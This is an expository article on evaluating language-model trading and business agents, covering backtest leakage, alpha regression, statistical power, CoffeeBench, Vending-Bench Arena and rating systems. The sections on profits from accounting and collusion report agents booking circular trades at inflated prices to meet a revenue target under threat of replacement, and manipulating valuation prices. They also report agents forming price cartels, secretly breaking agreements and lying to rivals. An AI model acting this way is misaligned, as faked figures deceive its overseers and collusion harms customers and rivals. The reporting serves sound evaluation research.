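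The results of Qian and colleagues do not support their conclusion that agents "consistently outperform simple buy & hold strategies". Of the 20 combinations of harness and model, none beat holding Tesla, two beat holding Bitcoin and five beat holding Ether. Those five all used the same harness, which produced identical results with every model, so they amount to one success. Sixteen beat holding BioMarin, but its shares fell by 6.89%, so an agent could do so by never buying any.

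Live contests like this one cannot leak the future to an agent, because it has not happened yet. But each contest gives only one short sample, and a model released next year can never trade those days live. A *backtest* replays past prices, so it can cover many years and testers can repeat it with any model, but the model's training data may include information about those years.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the risk-adjusted returns of trading agents fell by 51% to 62% after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. It also cites a backtest covering 20 years and more than 100 stocks, in which most of the advantages reported in shorter tests disappeared.

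### Market, style and alpha

To separate skill from a rising market, analysts ask how much of a return an investor could have earned without picking any stocks. They compare the agent's daily returns with those of a few *factors*, which are simple portfolios that follow a fixed rule:

agent's return − Treasury bill return = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + noise

The market factor is the return of a share index above Treasury bills. The other three factors, called *styles*, are the returns of small companies and of growth companies, each relative to the index, and of recent winners relative to recent losers. A regression finds the exposures, b₁ to b₄, that best fit the daily figures. *Alpha*, the average return left over, is the usual estimate of stock-picking skill.

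Suppose that in one year Treasury bills return 4%, the index returns 16%, and growth companies beat the index by 5 points. An agent earns 13%. Its exposure to the market, or *beta*, is 0.5, its exposure to growth is 0.2, and it has no exposure to size or momentum. The agent earned 9 points more than Treasury bills, of which the market accounts for 0.5 × 12 = 6 and growth for 0.2 × 5 = 1, so alpha is 2 points. The agent trailed the index by 3 points but beat a passive portfolio with the same exposures by 2 points.

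### rta-bench-1

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, applied this regression to 91 runs of six language models. The benchmark, rta-bench-1, replays three periods of the US stock market: the rally of January to November 2026, the bear market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Each agent starts with $100,000. After every fifth trading day it sees prices, indicators and headlines for 56 large companies and decides what to buy and sell. It can hold up to ten stocks. Its orders go through at the next morning's opening price, and it pays trading costs.

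| Model | Return in 2026 | Beta in 2026 | Alpha in 2026 | Alpha in 2022 | Alpha in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.59 | 1.8% | −0.5% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | 0.35 | 3.5% | −3.0% | −8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | 0.59 | −1.2% | −1.0% | −2.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | 0.70 | −1.6% | −8.9% | −9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 0.23 | −3.2% | 0.0% | −2.6% |
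| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | 0.19 | −8.7% | 2.7% | 7.7% |

Alphas are yearly rates, and all figures are averages over the runs in which the agents could not see company names or dates. An index fund returned 12.1% in the 2026 period, more than any model. Llama, a very small model that usually bought one stock and held it, had the worst alpha in 2026 and the best in the other two periods. This looks much more like luck than a change in skill.

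No run had a statistically significant alpha. This is only weak evidence that any one agent lacked skill, because a year of daily returns leaves alpha with a standard error of about 7.2 points. An agent with a true alpha of 5% a year, which would be outstanding for a fund manager, would reach significance only about one time in nine. The average alpha over all the runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the agents as a group probably gained nothing from their choice of stocks.

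In the median run, exposure to the market and styles accounted for 78% of the return, where Wang added up the sizes of all the parts regardless of whether they were gains or losses. However, the regression gives each run a single beta, even though the agents' exposure changed a lot. On average they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February 2020, 14% at its low in March, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. Selling low and buying back late can appear in such a regression as negative alpha, so Gemini's −9.2% in 2020 may reflect bad timing more than bad stock picking.

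Two runs of the same model in the same period, with different seeds, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the result about as much, by 5.4 points, although Wang had made small changes to the code in between. The seed only sets the false names that hide the companies, so most of this variation is probably model luck.

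An average difference of 5.2 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for one run. If six equally good models each ran once, the best would finish about 12 points ahead of the worst by chance alone. The 5.2-point average covers all three periods, and the variation in 2026 may have been smaller, but a single run of each model was not enough to rank them.

Wang also scored the 9,101 individual purchases and sales. For each one, a program replaced the stock 1,000 times with a random company from the same sector, keeping the date the same. The agents averaged the 54th percentile of these random choices, compared with the 50th expected of an agent without skill. Even if the 91 runs were independent, that average would have a standard error of 3 points, so 54 is close to what chance would produce. The stocks that agents sold beat the index by 0.32% over the next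 five trading days, which suggests that the agents tended to sell too early.

A fixed rule that follows price trends returned 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020, beating every model's average in both years. Wang presents this as evidence that a simple rule makes more money than an AI agent. But it was the best of five rules, and in 2026 the other four returned between −6.5% and 4.9%, which was less than four of the six models made. The 2020 result also benefits from hindsight, because the list of 56 companies contains ones that are large today. Holding equal amounts of all 56 would have returned 40.1% that year, compared with 17.2% for the index.

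### Chinese stocks without names

In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test, KTD-FIN, using stocks of the 300 large Chinese companies in the CSI 300 index. Ten models traded over the period from January 2024 to April 2026. They saw only prices and trading volumes, with false names and dates in place of the real ones.

Their method handles changing exposures better than a single beta does. For each trading day, it compares all the stocks to estimate how much of each one's return came from the overall market and from nine styles. It then multiplies the unexplained part of each stock's return by that stock's share of the agent's portfolio, and adds up the results to get the agent's selection alpha for that day.

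| Model | Rank by total return | Market | Style | Selection alpha | Rank by selection alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1 | 41.8% | 29.2% | −0.7% | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 40.0% | 11.8% | −14.9% | 6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 3 | 42.5% | 15.5% | −4.7% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 35.0% | 16.6% | 0.2% | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10 | 32.1% | 22.0% | −77.8% | 10 |

Nine of the ten models had negative selection alpha, and the tenth was barely above zero. Zhu and colleagues conclude that market and style exposure largely explain the returns. This is true of the leading models, but the differences between models come mostly from selection. Returns from selection vary by 78 points across the models, compared with 13 for market exposure and 17 for style.

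Fees may explain some of the apparently bad stock selection. The four models with the worst selection alpha turned over their portfolios 73 to 101 times a year, compared with 14 to 44 times for the other six. Buying and then selling a stock costs about 0.2%, so doing this with the whole portfolio a hundred times would cost roughly 20% a year. If the returns in this analysis are after fees, overtrading could account for a large part of the losses.

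### Knowing the future by accident

Hiding names matters because models recognize them. With real names visible, the model that Zhu and colleagues studied most closely bought the distiller Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader", although it had received only price data. To check that the disguise worked, they asked ten models to identify 200 disguised stocks and dates. The best model got both roughly right only 1.5% of the time, even with five guesses at the company.

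A model can also have memorized a period's price movements without profiting from them. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without showing it any data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real movements was 0.69, against 0.25 for dates after its training cutoff. Yet showing it the stocks' real names did not improve its forecasts. In 43 pairs of runs with and without names, the named runs returned 1.3 points more on average, mainly because the agents held more stock. Other agents might make better use of what they have memorized, so testers should still check for memorization.

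News can leak future information into a backtest even when the model has memorized nothing about the period. Suppose a company reports good earnings at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after the market closes. A backtest that matches headlines to prices by date will let an agent read the report and buy at the 4:00 price, which was set before the report came out.

Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that buys a stock after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 32.0 basis points a trade (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent) when it matched headlines by date and traded at closing prices. It lost 6.7 basis points a trade when it could use each headline only from its minute of publication and traded at the next opening price. Nearly all the difference came from 178 headlines published after the close.

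Leaks like this can be hard to find. Wang's program checks for them by replacing all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, information from the future has reached it. Wang planted 48 leaks to test the check. It caught 36 when the chosen days were spread evenly through the period and all 48 when they were days the agent traded.

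### How long a record must be

The *Sharpe ratio* is an investment's average yearly return above Treasury bills divided by its volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly returns. After *T* years, the standard error of the average return is the volatility divided by √*T*. The *t value*, which is the average divided by its standard error, is therefore

t = Sharpe ratio × √*T*

The expected t value reaches 2, roughly the usual threshold for significance, after (2 ÷ Sharpe ratio)² years. An 80% chance of passing takes about twice as long:

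| True Sharpe ratio | Years for an expected t value of 2 | Years for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (roughly the US stock market) | 25 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

Recording the account's value every minute instead of every day does not shorten these times, because the average return depends only on the account's starting and ending values. Few language models stay in service for even four years.

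*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models over 50 trading days with live prices. GPT-4.1 did best in US stocks, with a return of 6.25% and a Sharpe ratio of 2.64. Over 50 days, about a fifth of a trading year, that Sharpe ratio gives a t value of 2.64 × √(50/252), or 1.2. This t value is also for the best of 21 models, all of which made money in stocks. On Polymarket, where people bet on events such as interest rate changes, 17 of the 21 lost money, and GPT-4.1 lost 34%.

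The models' Sharpe ratios in stocks and on Polymarket were almost uncorrelated. Yu and colleagues conclude that each market needs its own strategy, but luck would produce the same pattern. To show that the agents were not guessing, they recalculated the returns as if every decision had come a few days late. Delays lowered returns by about 2% on Polymarket, but a two-day delay in stocks slightly raised them. The test therefore gives some evidence that the agents reacted usefully to news on Polymarket, but none that they did so in stocks.

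A high t value does not prove skill either. Buying Tesla and holding it throughout Agent Market Arena had a Sharpe ratio of 6.00 and a t value of about 2.4, which would pass the usual significance test even though the strategy involved no decisions after the first day. A better measure divides the agent's average lead over a passive alternative by the standard deviation of that lead. Qwen3.6-Plus beat the Chinese index by 48 percentage points in 27 months, but its ratio is 0.48 and the t value is 0.7. A lead with that ratio would take about 17 years to pass the significance test.

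Researchers who study investment funds have much longer records and still find skill hard to detect. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010), Eugene Fama and Kenneth French analysed US funds from 1984 to 2006. Among thousands of funds, some will have excellent records by chance, so Fama and French simulated the full set of results as if no fund had any alpha. They drew the same random months for every fund because real funds share one history. Few funds did well enough to suggest that their skill covered their costs. With costs added back, the results showed some evidence of both good and bad managers at the extremes.

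The same reasoning applies to a leaderboard of AI traders. If Wang's 91 runs were independent, four or five should have shown a significant alpha by luck alone, and none did. But the runs shared models and market days. If they amounted to only 18 independent results, one for each model in each period, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing no significant alpha.

### Alpha Arena

In October 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season of this contest, Alpha Arena. Every two to three minutes, each model received prices and indicators for six cryptocurrencies, but no news. It could borrow money to bet that prices would rise or fall.

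ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances: $12,231 for Qwen3 Max, $10,489 for DeepSeek, $5,799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $5,445 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, $4,208 for Grok 4 and $4,126 for GPT-5. The season lasted about 17 days, so a trader would need a true Sharpe ratio above 9 to expect a t value of 2. A follow-up season in US stocks, in November and December 2025, lasted two weeks.

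One of Claude's trades shows how much could depend on a single price movement. With about $10,260 in its account, it bought $67,000 worth of Bitcoin. It planned to sell if the price rose by 2.8%, for a gain of about $1,840, or fell by 1.5%, for a loss of about $1,030. The price rose, and within 16 hours Claude's account had grown by 18%. Two weeks later, it had lost that gain and 42% of its original stake.

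The standings also depended heavily on the closing date. The blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) reports that DeepSeek and Qwen had both more than doubled their money by October 27, a week before the end. In the post's simulation, random trading with similar borrowing did as well as the leader about 10% of the time. If that is the chance for one random trader, at least one of six independent random traders would do as well as the leader about 47% of the time.

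Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck and that one season could not identify the best model. But the standings do show that four of the six models took enough risk to lose between 42% and 59% of their money in under three weeks.

### What real money can measure sooner

Nof1 argues for using real money on the grounds that simulated trading leaves out the difficulties of carrying out trades, and that a live contest can test whether models follow rules and control risk. A backtest, for example, has to assume when an order goes through and at what price.

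*How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) tests how much rankings of traders depend on assumptions about how orders are carried out. Five language models and seven fixed strategies traded the same artificial price histories, first with instant orders at the closing price and then with delays, extra costs and some incomplete orders. In a volatile market with two assets, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was only 0.21, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. About 60% of pairs of traders stayed in the same order. The top five were all fixed strategies with instant orders, but four of the top five were language models under the more realistic conditions.

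Tau was 0.82 in a calm market, compared with 0.24 in the volatile one. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.48 to 0.94 for the calm market and 0.00 to 0.52 for the volatile one, and each test lasted only 12 decisions. Expanding the volatile market to ten assets raised tau to 0.85 for a slightly smaller group of strategies. Xue's results do not show that backtest rankings are usually wrong, but they support rerunning a close ranking with different assumptions. Live trading avoids those assumptions, but a $10,000 account cannot show what would happen to orders large enough to move the price.

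Risk also takes much less time to measure than average return. After 50 days, GPT-4.1's volatility in *LiveTradeBench* was 10.5%, with a standard error of about one percentage point if its daily returns followed a bell curve. The standard error of its average yearly return was about 24 points. Evaluators can therefore identify which agents take large risks within a few months, long before they can tell which are good at picking stocks.

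The same is true of following instructions. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash whenever the market looked uncertain or risky. The instruction reduced the share in stocks in all six pairs of runs, by 30.3 points on average, and reduced the account's largest fall by 9.4 points. Its effect on returns could have been anything from a loss of 19.4 points to a gain of 4.5. In Alpha Arena, Claude kept to its exit plan for the Bitcoin trade through 443 consecutive checks, but this was only one trade, and the rising price made it a fairly easy test.

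Wang got the result about cash from a backtest, so testing whether an agent follows its limits does not require real money. It makes more sense to run that test in many replayed markets, including crashes, and then use a small live account to check that the agent's orders go through as expected.

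## Economies that several agents share

Agents in a small simulated market affect one another, whereas agents that trade $10,000 accounts on a real stock market hardly do. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade in which two farms together grow at most 20 kg of high-grade beans a day. Each of the two roasters can process 50 kg a day, so the first to buy can leave the other with no high-grade beans.

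Agents also compete directly for customers in Vending-Bench Arena, where Andon Labs puts their vending machines at the same location and scores each agent individually. A Ukrainian news report, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

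An agent that is ahead can also profit from the ones behind. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 sent its Arena rivals to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to those desperate for stock. An agent that finds a cheap wholesaler by luck in the first week may therefore lower the other agents' balances as well as raise its own.

### Several balances from one market

When six agents spend a year in one market, the tester gets six balances but only one draw of that market. If one agent happens to start a price war in March, all six balances reflect it.

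If a market's total profit is fixed, every extra dollar for one agent comes from the others. Among *k* equally good agents, the correlation between any two balances is then −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.2 with six agents, −0.5 with three and −1 with two. With three agents, the standard error of the gap between any two is √1.5, or 1.22, times what it would be in separate markets, according to the formula for comparing agents in shared worlds. Shared weather and holidays raise the correlation, so a tester can't assume its sign.

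As with shared worlds, the safe method is to calculate the gap between agents within each game first, then average the gaps. If agent A beats agent B by $4,000, $3,000 and $2,000 in three games and loses by $1,000 in a fourth, its average lead is $2,000, with a standard error of $1,080. The sample size is four games, however many agents played in each, so a 95% interval for the average lead runs from about −$1,400 to $5,400.

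Filling all six places with copies of one model doesn't produce six independent observations. If the total profit is fixed, the copies will average one sixth of it however good or bad the model is.

### CoffeeBench

CoffeeBench has six firms. Two farms sell green beans to two roasters, which sell roasted coffee to two retailers, which sell it to simulated consumers. Each firm starts with $7,000 and a little stock, and tries to maximize its net income over 90 days. The firms bargain through messages and repeated offers, and can buy on credit. Green beans keep for 60 days and roasted coffee for 21. Bad weather cuts the harvest for a week, and a two-week festival quadruples consumer demand. One farm is reliable, while the other has lower costs but often delivers late or short, which its customers have to learn from experience.

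The tested model always runs Roaster A, at its highest reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms at somewhat lower effort. Sugiura and colleagues gave each tested model three runs with different seeds. A run costs $124 in fees on average, slightly more than half of it for the other five firms.

| Roaster A | Its net income (± standard deviation) | Rival roaster | Both farms | All six firms |
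|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 ± 3,541 | $2,200 | $3,100 | $44,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 ± 773 | $3,500 | $10,500 | $54,300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 ± 1,424 | −$400 | $10,400 | $51,500 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 ± 863 | $400 | $5,300 | $38,600 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 ± 583 | $3,500 | $5,500 | $35,100 |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 ± 869 | $900 | $9,700 | $33,400 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 ± 24 | $200 | $12,700 | $43,200 |
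| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 ± 1,021 | −$1,000 | $8,800 | $29,500 |
| Fixed rule | $3,163 ± 3,475 | $10,300 | $4,500 | $34,800 |
| Doing nothing | −$2,806 ± 0 | $15,700 | $700 | $14,600 |

Sonnet and Astra are well ahead of the other models, but three runs of each are too few to show which of the two is better. Sonnet's average is $1,556 higher than Astra's. The two averages have standard errors of $2,044 and $446, so the difference has a standard error of about $2,090 and is only 0.7 standard errors from zero. With three runs each, two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about half the time. Confirming a difference of $1,556 would take about 43 runs of each model, by the formula in the section on the number of runs, and would cost roughly $12,000 in total.

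Sonnet and Astra also made their money in different ways. On average, Sonnet offered the farms 15% less than they asked, and it ended up paying about $4 a kilogram when other models paid $5 to $7. Astra had the highest revenue and sent more than half of its commands from a trading program it wrote. Sugiura and colleagues point out that Sonnet's lead is largely a transfer from the farms, which had only two roasters to sell to. An owner would still benefit from the money, but in a market with twenty roasters the farms could sell to someone else.

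The fixed rule sets prices from its own costs and recent market prices, and stocks up for the festival. The standard deviation of its results is larger than their mean. Its policy is the same in every run, so all of the variation comes from the seeds and the five language-model firms it trades with. A roaster that never trades loses the same $2,806 in every run, which is $2,700 in running costs plus $176 of spoiled coffee, minus about $70 in interest earned.

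The rule is an imprecise benchmark because the standard error of its average is about $2,000. The results therefore do not establish Sugiura and colleagues' claim that GLM, DeepSeek and Gemini are worse than the rule. Even Gemini's shortfall is only 1.6 standard errors. In a second set of runs with a different harness, the rule averaged $1,907 and DeepSeek finished slightly above it. More runs of the rule would be a cheap way to make the comparison more precise, since only the background firms cost money.

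### Other opponents and other seats

Sugiura and colleagues also ran five of the models for 30 days with a weaker background model, Qwen3.8-Flash, and then, with Sonnet as the background model again, as a farmer and as a retailer.

| Model | Roaster, Sonnet background | Roaster, Qwen background | Farmer | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $4,324 | $7,920 | $2,342 | $6,975 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $3,046 | $7,437 | $1,507 | $8,367 |
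| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1,854 | $3,456 | $2,552 | $6,423 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $1,122 | $1,168 | $1,465 | $2,369 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $740 | $783 | $1,199 | $3,608 |

The five roasters ranked in the same order with both background models, which would happen by luck only one time in 120. The gaps between them changed a lot, however. Weaker opponents raised the top three models' income by 83% to 144% and Gemini's and Kimi's by about 5%, so apparently only the better agents could take advantage of weaker opponents.

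Sonnet may have placed first in the main runs because it was bargaining with copies of itself and could predict their responses. Its lead over Astra shrank from $1,278 to $483 when Qwen replaced the copies, but with three runs each, the results are far too noisy to show that familiarity helped.

The same three models led in every role, but Opus was the best farmer and Astra the best retailer. Opus's lead as a farmer was only 0.3 standard errors. Astra's lead over Sonnet as a retailer was 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that the best model depends on the role.

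### A fixed field or a free-for-all

A *fixed field*, as in CoffeeBench, gives every tested model the same opponents. This design suits a firm that wants to know how much an agent would make among these competitors in an existing market. Each model's games are separate, so adding a ninth model would not change the scores of the first eight. However, a developer could tune an agent to exploit the predictable behavior of the background model that runs the opponents, and new models can't be compared with earlier ones after the provider withdraws that background model. Using a background model with downloadable weights would prevent the second problem.

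In a *free-for-all*, such as Vending-Bench Arena, the tested models play against each other. This measures which model does best against the others, so every result depends on which other models took part.

In CoffeeBench, an agent's earnings can depend heavily on how the rival roaster, Roaster A, behaves. The same Sonnet agent, at the same settings, made $2,200 when Sonnet at higher effort ran Roaster A, $10,300 when Roaster A followed the fixed rule, and $15,700 when Roaster A did nothing. The last figure is almost exactly what the winning model earned against an active rival.

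The Arena's rankings also differ from those of the solo test. Andon Labs ran four games between three new models in September 2026. The Japanese-language site TechFeed gives approximate balances for a round in July.

| Round | Model | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| September | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
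| July | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |

In both rounds, two models swapped places. Competition cost Opus 5.5 only 12% of its solo balance and Grok 25%, so Opus may cope better with rivals. But the two finished only $164 apart in the Arena, and four games are too few to confirm such a small difference. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, but if the three models were equally good, one of them would still win at least three games a third of the time. GPT-6 Sol's large lead in the solo test is better evidence that it is the strongest.

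The July balances are lower than September's, but this doesn't show that the newer models are better competitors, because the models in each group competed only against each other. Testers can't run every possible group, since the 63 models on the solo leaderboard would make 39,711 groups of three. They have to choose some groups and turn the placings into ratings, which requires further assumptions.

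A fixed field of opponents seems the better default for ranking models by business skill, provided the tester repeats the test with two or three quite different fields. A free-for-all is worth the extra noise when the tested models will meet in practice, or when the tester wants to see how they treat one another.

### Rotating the seats

Some places in a market are better than others. With two agents, the tester can run each world twice, swapping the agents' places for the second run. If A leads by $3,000 from the better place and trails by $1,000 from the worse one, then A's advantage over B is (3,000 − 1,000) ÷ 2 = $1,000, and the better place is worth (3,000 + 1,000) ÷ 2 = $2,000 more than the worse one.

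Agents' positions in a shared economy can differ even when the designers meant them to be equal. When Sonnet ran both of CoffeeBench's roasters at the same setting for 30 days, Roaster A made $3,800 and Roaster B made $2,800. The gap may be luck, since the standard deviation of Sonnet's 30-day results was about $1,100. It cannot distort the ranking, because every tested model ran Roaster A.

With three agents, a rotation takes three games. In this example, the corner location comes with a $700 stake, the middle one with $500 and the back one with $300, and the agents act in a fixed order each morning:

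| Game | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corner, acts 1st | Middle, acts 2nd | Back, acts 3rd |
| 2 | Middle, acts 3rd | Back, acts 1st | Corner, acts 2nd |
| 3 | Back, acts 2nd | Corner, acts 3rd | Middle, acts 1st |

Every agent gets each location and each position in the move order once. The table also pairs each location with each position once, so the agent on the corner doesn't always act first. To find out whether an advantage came from the location or from its stake, the tester would have to rotate the stakes separately. The tester doesn't need to rotate move order if the program draws it at random, as CoffeeBench does for actions in the same simulated minute.

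The tester should run all three games with the same seed and average each agent's results. One rotation gives one observation of the gap between two agents, and further rotations with new seeds give more.

When dollar results are averaged across roles, the role that earns the most has the most influence on the average. Over CoffeeBench's three roles, Sonnet averages $4,547 and Astra $4,307, but 65% of Astra's total comes from the retailer role. Comparing each result with that of a fixed rule in the same role, as suggested earlier, would reduce this problem.

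### Profits from accounting

An agent can also raise its score without selling to anyone who wants the product. In CoffeeBench's main runs, no tested model traded with or messaged the rival roaster. Sugiura and colleagues then told both roasters that the board would replace them unless they reached $20,000 of revenue in 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target. GPT-6 Astra ran Roaster A.

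When another copy of Astra ran Roaster B, each sold the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each recorded $30,000 of revenue and ended up with about as much coffee as before. Astra made these *circular trades* in all three runs with a second Astra, all three with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and two of three with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Sonnet refused them every time.

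Changing the target from revenue to $8,000 in net income did not remove the temptation. Two Astra agents each sold the other a kilogram of green beans for $12,000. Each recorded a profit of almost $12,000 on its sale, while the kilogram it had bought stayed on its books as an asset worth $12,000. One later turned down real orders from both retailers because roasting would have used up the expensive beans first.

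CoffeeBench's usual remedy is to revalue everything at the end of the run. The program writes unsold goods down to their recent market price if that is lower than their cost. It also ignores trades between firms that traded in the opposite direction too, and caps the price of each product. With the net-income target, inflated circular trades took place in 6 of 12 runs without this revaluation and in one run with it.

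Agents could still manipulate the market price. Near the end of the run, two Astra agents stopped selling high-grade coffee to the retailers, then sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation would accept. A scorer should therefore take prices from trades that the tested agents cannot arrange among themselves, or use a clearance price fixed in advance. Counting only cash would also defeat these schemes, because the circular trades were on 90-day credit and required no payment within the month. But it would ignore honest firms' stock and unpaid invoices.

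Adding a one-sentence warning about an external auditor to the prompt also worked, and none of three runs with two Astra agents had an inflated circular trade. The agents instead chased revenue by selling real coffee below cost, and Roaster A lost an average of $2,065. This is legal but a poor way to run a company, and the fault lies with a target that ignored profit.

### Profits from collusion

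Better accounting cannot detect a price cartel, because the payments from customers are real. Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Miranda (2026), in *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir*, adds that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 promised Kimi K3 a year-long pact, secretly broke it 12 days later, and took another week to admit it.

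Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 comes from the solo test, where there were no other agents to form a cartel with, though Miranda also presents it as a victory over these rivals. Lies to suppliers could still have contributed to the balance. In the Arena, Opus 5 finished slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

How much the cartels earned is unknown. When members keep to the agreed price, all their balances rise, so a whole round may look more skilful without any change in the ranking. An agent that secretly undercuts that price can gain on all the others. A tester could estimate the effect of collusion by replaying the same worlds with messages between rivals switched off, or with opponents that refuse to collude.

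Testers should publish each agent's balance and its record of conduct separately, and let a buyer decide which agents to rule out. If testers instead subtract a fine from the balance for every offense, an agent fined $500 for a lie worth $600 still profits from lying, and readers can't tell from the combined number whether a low score came from bad trading or bad behavior.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context (the text it could see) at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This definition excludes honest mistakes, but it may also miss lies that the model never spelled out in its reasoning.

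Testers also have to check each new version, because conduct does not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8 as a step in the right direction and Claude Fable 5 as a step back. Opus 5 formed cartels, but the later Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and never took part.

Evaluators should record proposed deals as well as completed ones, since a deal requires both sides to agree. Astra offered Sonnet a circular trade on the first day, and Sonnet turned it down. A log of only completed trades would make Astra look honest in those runs, even though Sonnet's honesty prevented the trade.

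## What tournament rating systems teach

A leaderboard for shared markets has to compare many agents that never competed in the same market. Chess and card players do this with *ratings*, numbers estimated from past contests to predict future ones. Card games are the better guide for a simulated business because their organizers remove much of the luck before ratings are calculated.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on Kaggle Game Arena, Google's platform for games between language models, in which ten models play two-player Texas hold'em. Both players start every hand with 100 *big blinds* (the larger of the two compulsory bets), whatever happened in the hand before. Without this reset, a player who won a large pot early could bet more afterwards, and the later hands would count for more. Each pair of models plays 20,000 hands, half of which repeat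 earlier deals with the seats and cards swapped.

### Playing the same cards twice

Bridge players have long used this idea. In *duplicate bridge*, several tables play the same deal, and each partnership compares its score with those of others who held the same cards. Suppose one team's pair promises in the bidding to take ten tricks with spades as trumps, takes them, and scores 420 points. At another table, the rival team's pair also takes ten tricks but scores only 170, because it promised only eight and so misses a bonus. Both pairs held the same cards and took the same number of tricks, so the 250-point gap comes from the bidding.

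Poker has only two sides at the table, so the same players meet the deal again from opposite seats:

| Hand | A holds | B holds | A's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Two aces | Two kings | +60 chips |
| Replay | Two kings | Two aces | −35 chips |
| Average | | | +12.5 chips |

After the original hand, A looks 60 chips better, but the aces were worth 47.5 chips to whoever held them, and A's own advantage was only 12.5. Some luck remains, because either player may bluff in one hand and not in the other. In Game Arena, the models also have access to the earlier hands of a 100-hand episode, so they may play the same cards with different information about each other.

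The equivalent for a business is to rotate seats as described earlier, using the same seed for each game. This removes less luck than it does in poker, because a poker hand ends after a few decisions, while two shops have a year to diverge.

A tester could also split the year into twelve one-month games and reset the stake each time. If money grows in proportion to the stake and every month is alike, this loses no information, because a year's log growth is the sum of the log growth in each month. The tester can then estimate how much growth varies from month to month.

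In most simulated businesses, though, short games would reward different behavior than a year-long game. The advertising campaign from the earlier example loses $200 in every four-week game, so the winner of a series of such games would never buy it. Monthly resets would also rescue an agent heading for bankruptcy in August, and no agent would benefit in June from having treated a supplier well in March. Starting some games from a shop saved at midyear would restore some of these long-term effects, but agents would still get no credit for building the shop. Short games suit skills that a business uses repeatedly, such as haggling, but testing investment and survival still requires a whole year.

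### From results to ratings

The *Elo* system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, predicts a result from the difference between two ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. After each game, both ratings change:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted chance)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move. Suppose A has 1,600 points, B has 1,400, and K is 32. A has a 76% chance of winning, so a win adds 32 × 0.24 = 7.7 points and a loss subtracts 24.3. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

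The *Bradley–Terry* model makes the same kind of prediction but uses all the results at once. It gives each player a strength:

chance that A beats B = A's strength ÷ (A's strength + B's strength)

A program searches for the strengths that make the observed results most likely. If A wins 30 of 40 games against B, A's estimated strength is three times B's, a gap of 400 × log₁₀ 3 = 191 points on the Elo scale. Each pair in Game Arena's chess contest plays 40 games, which gives only a rough estimate of the gap between those two players. In this example, the 95% interval runs from about 67 to 315 points.

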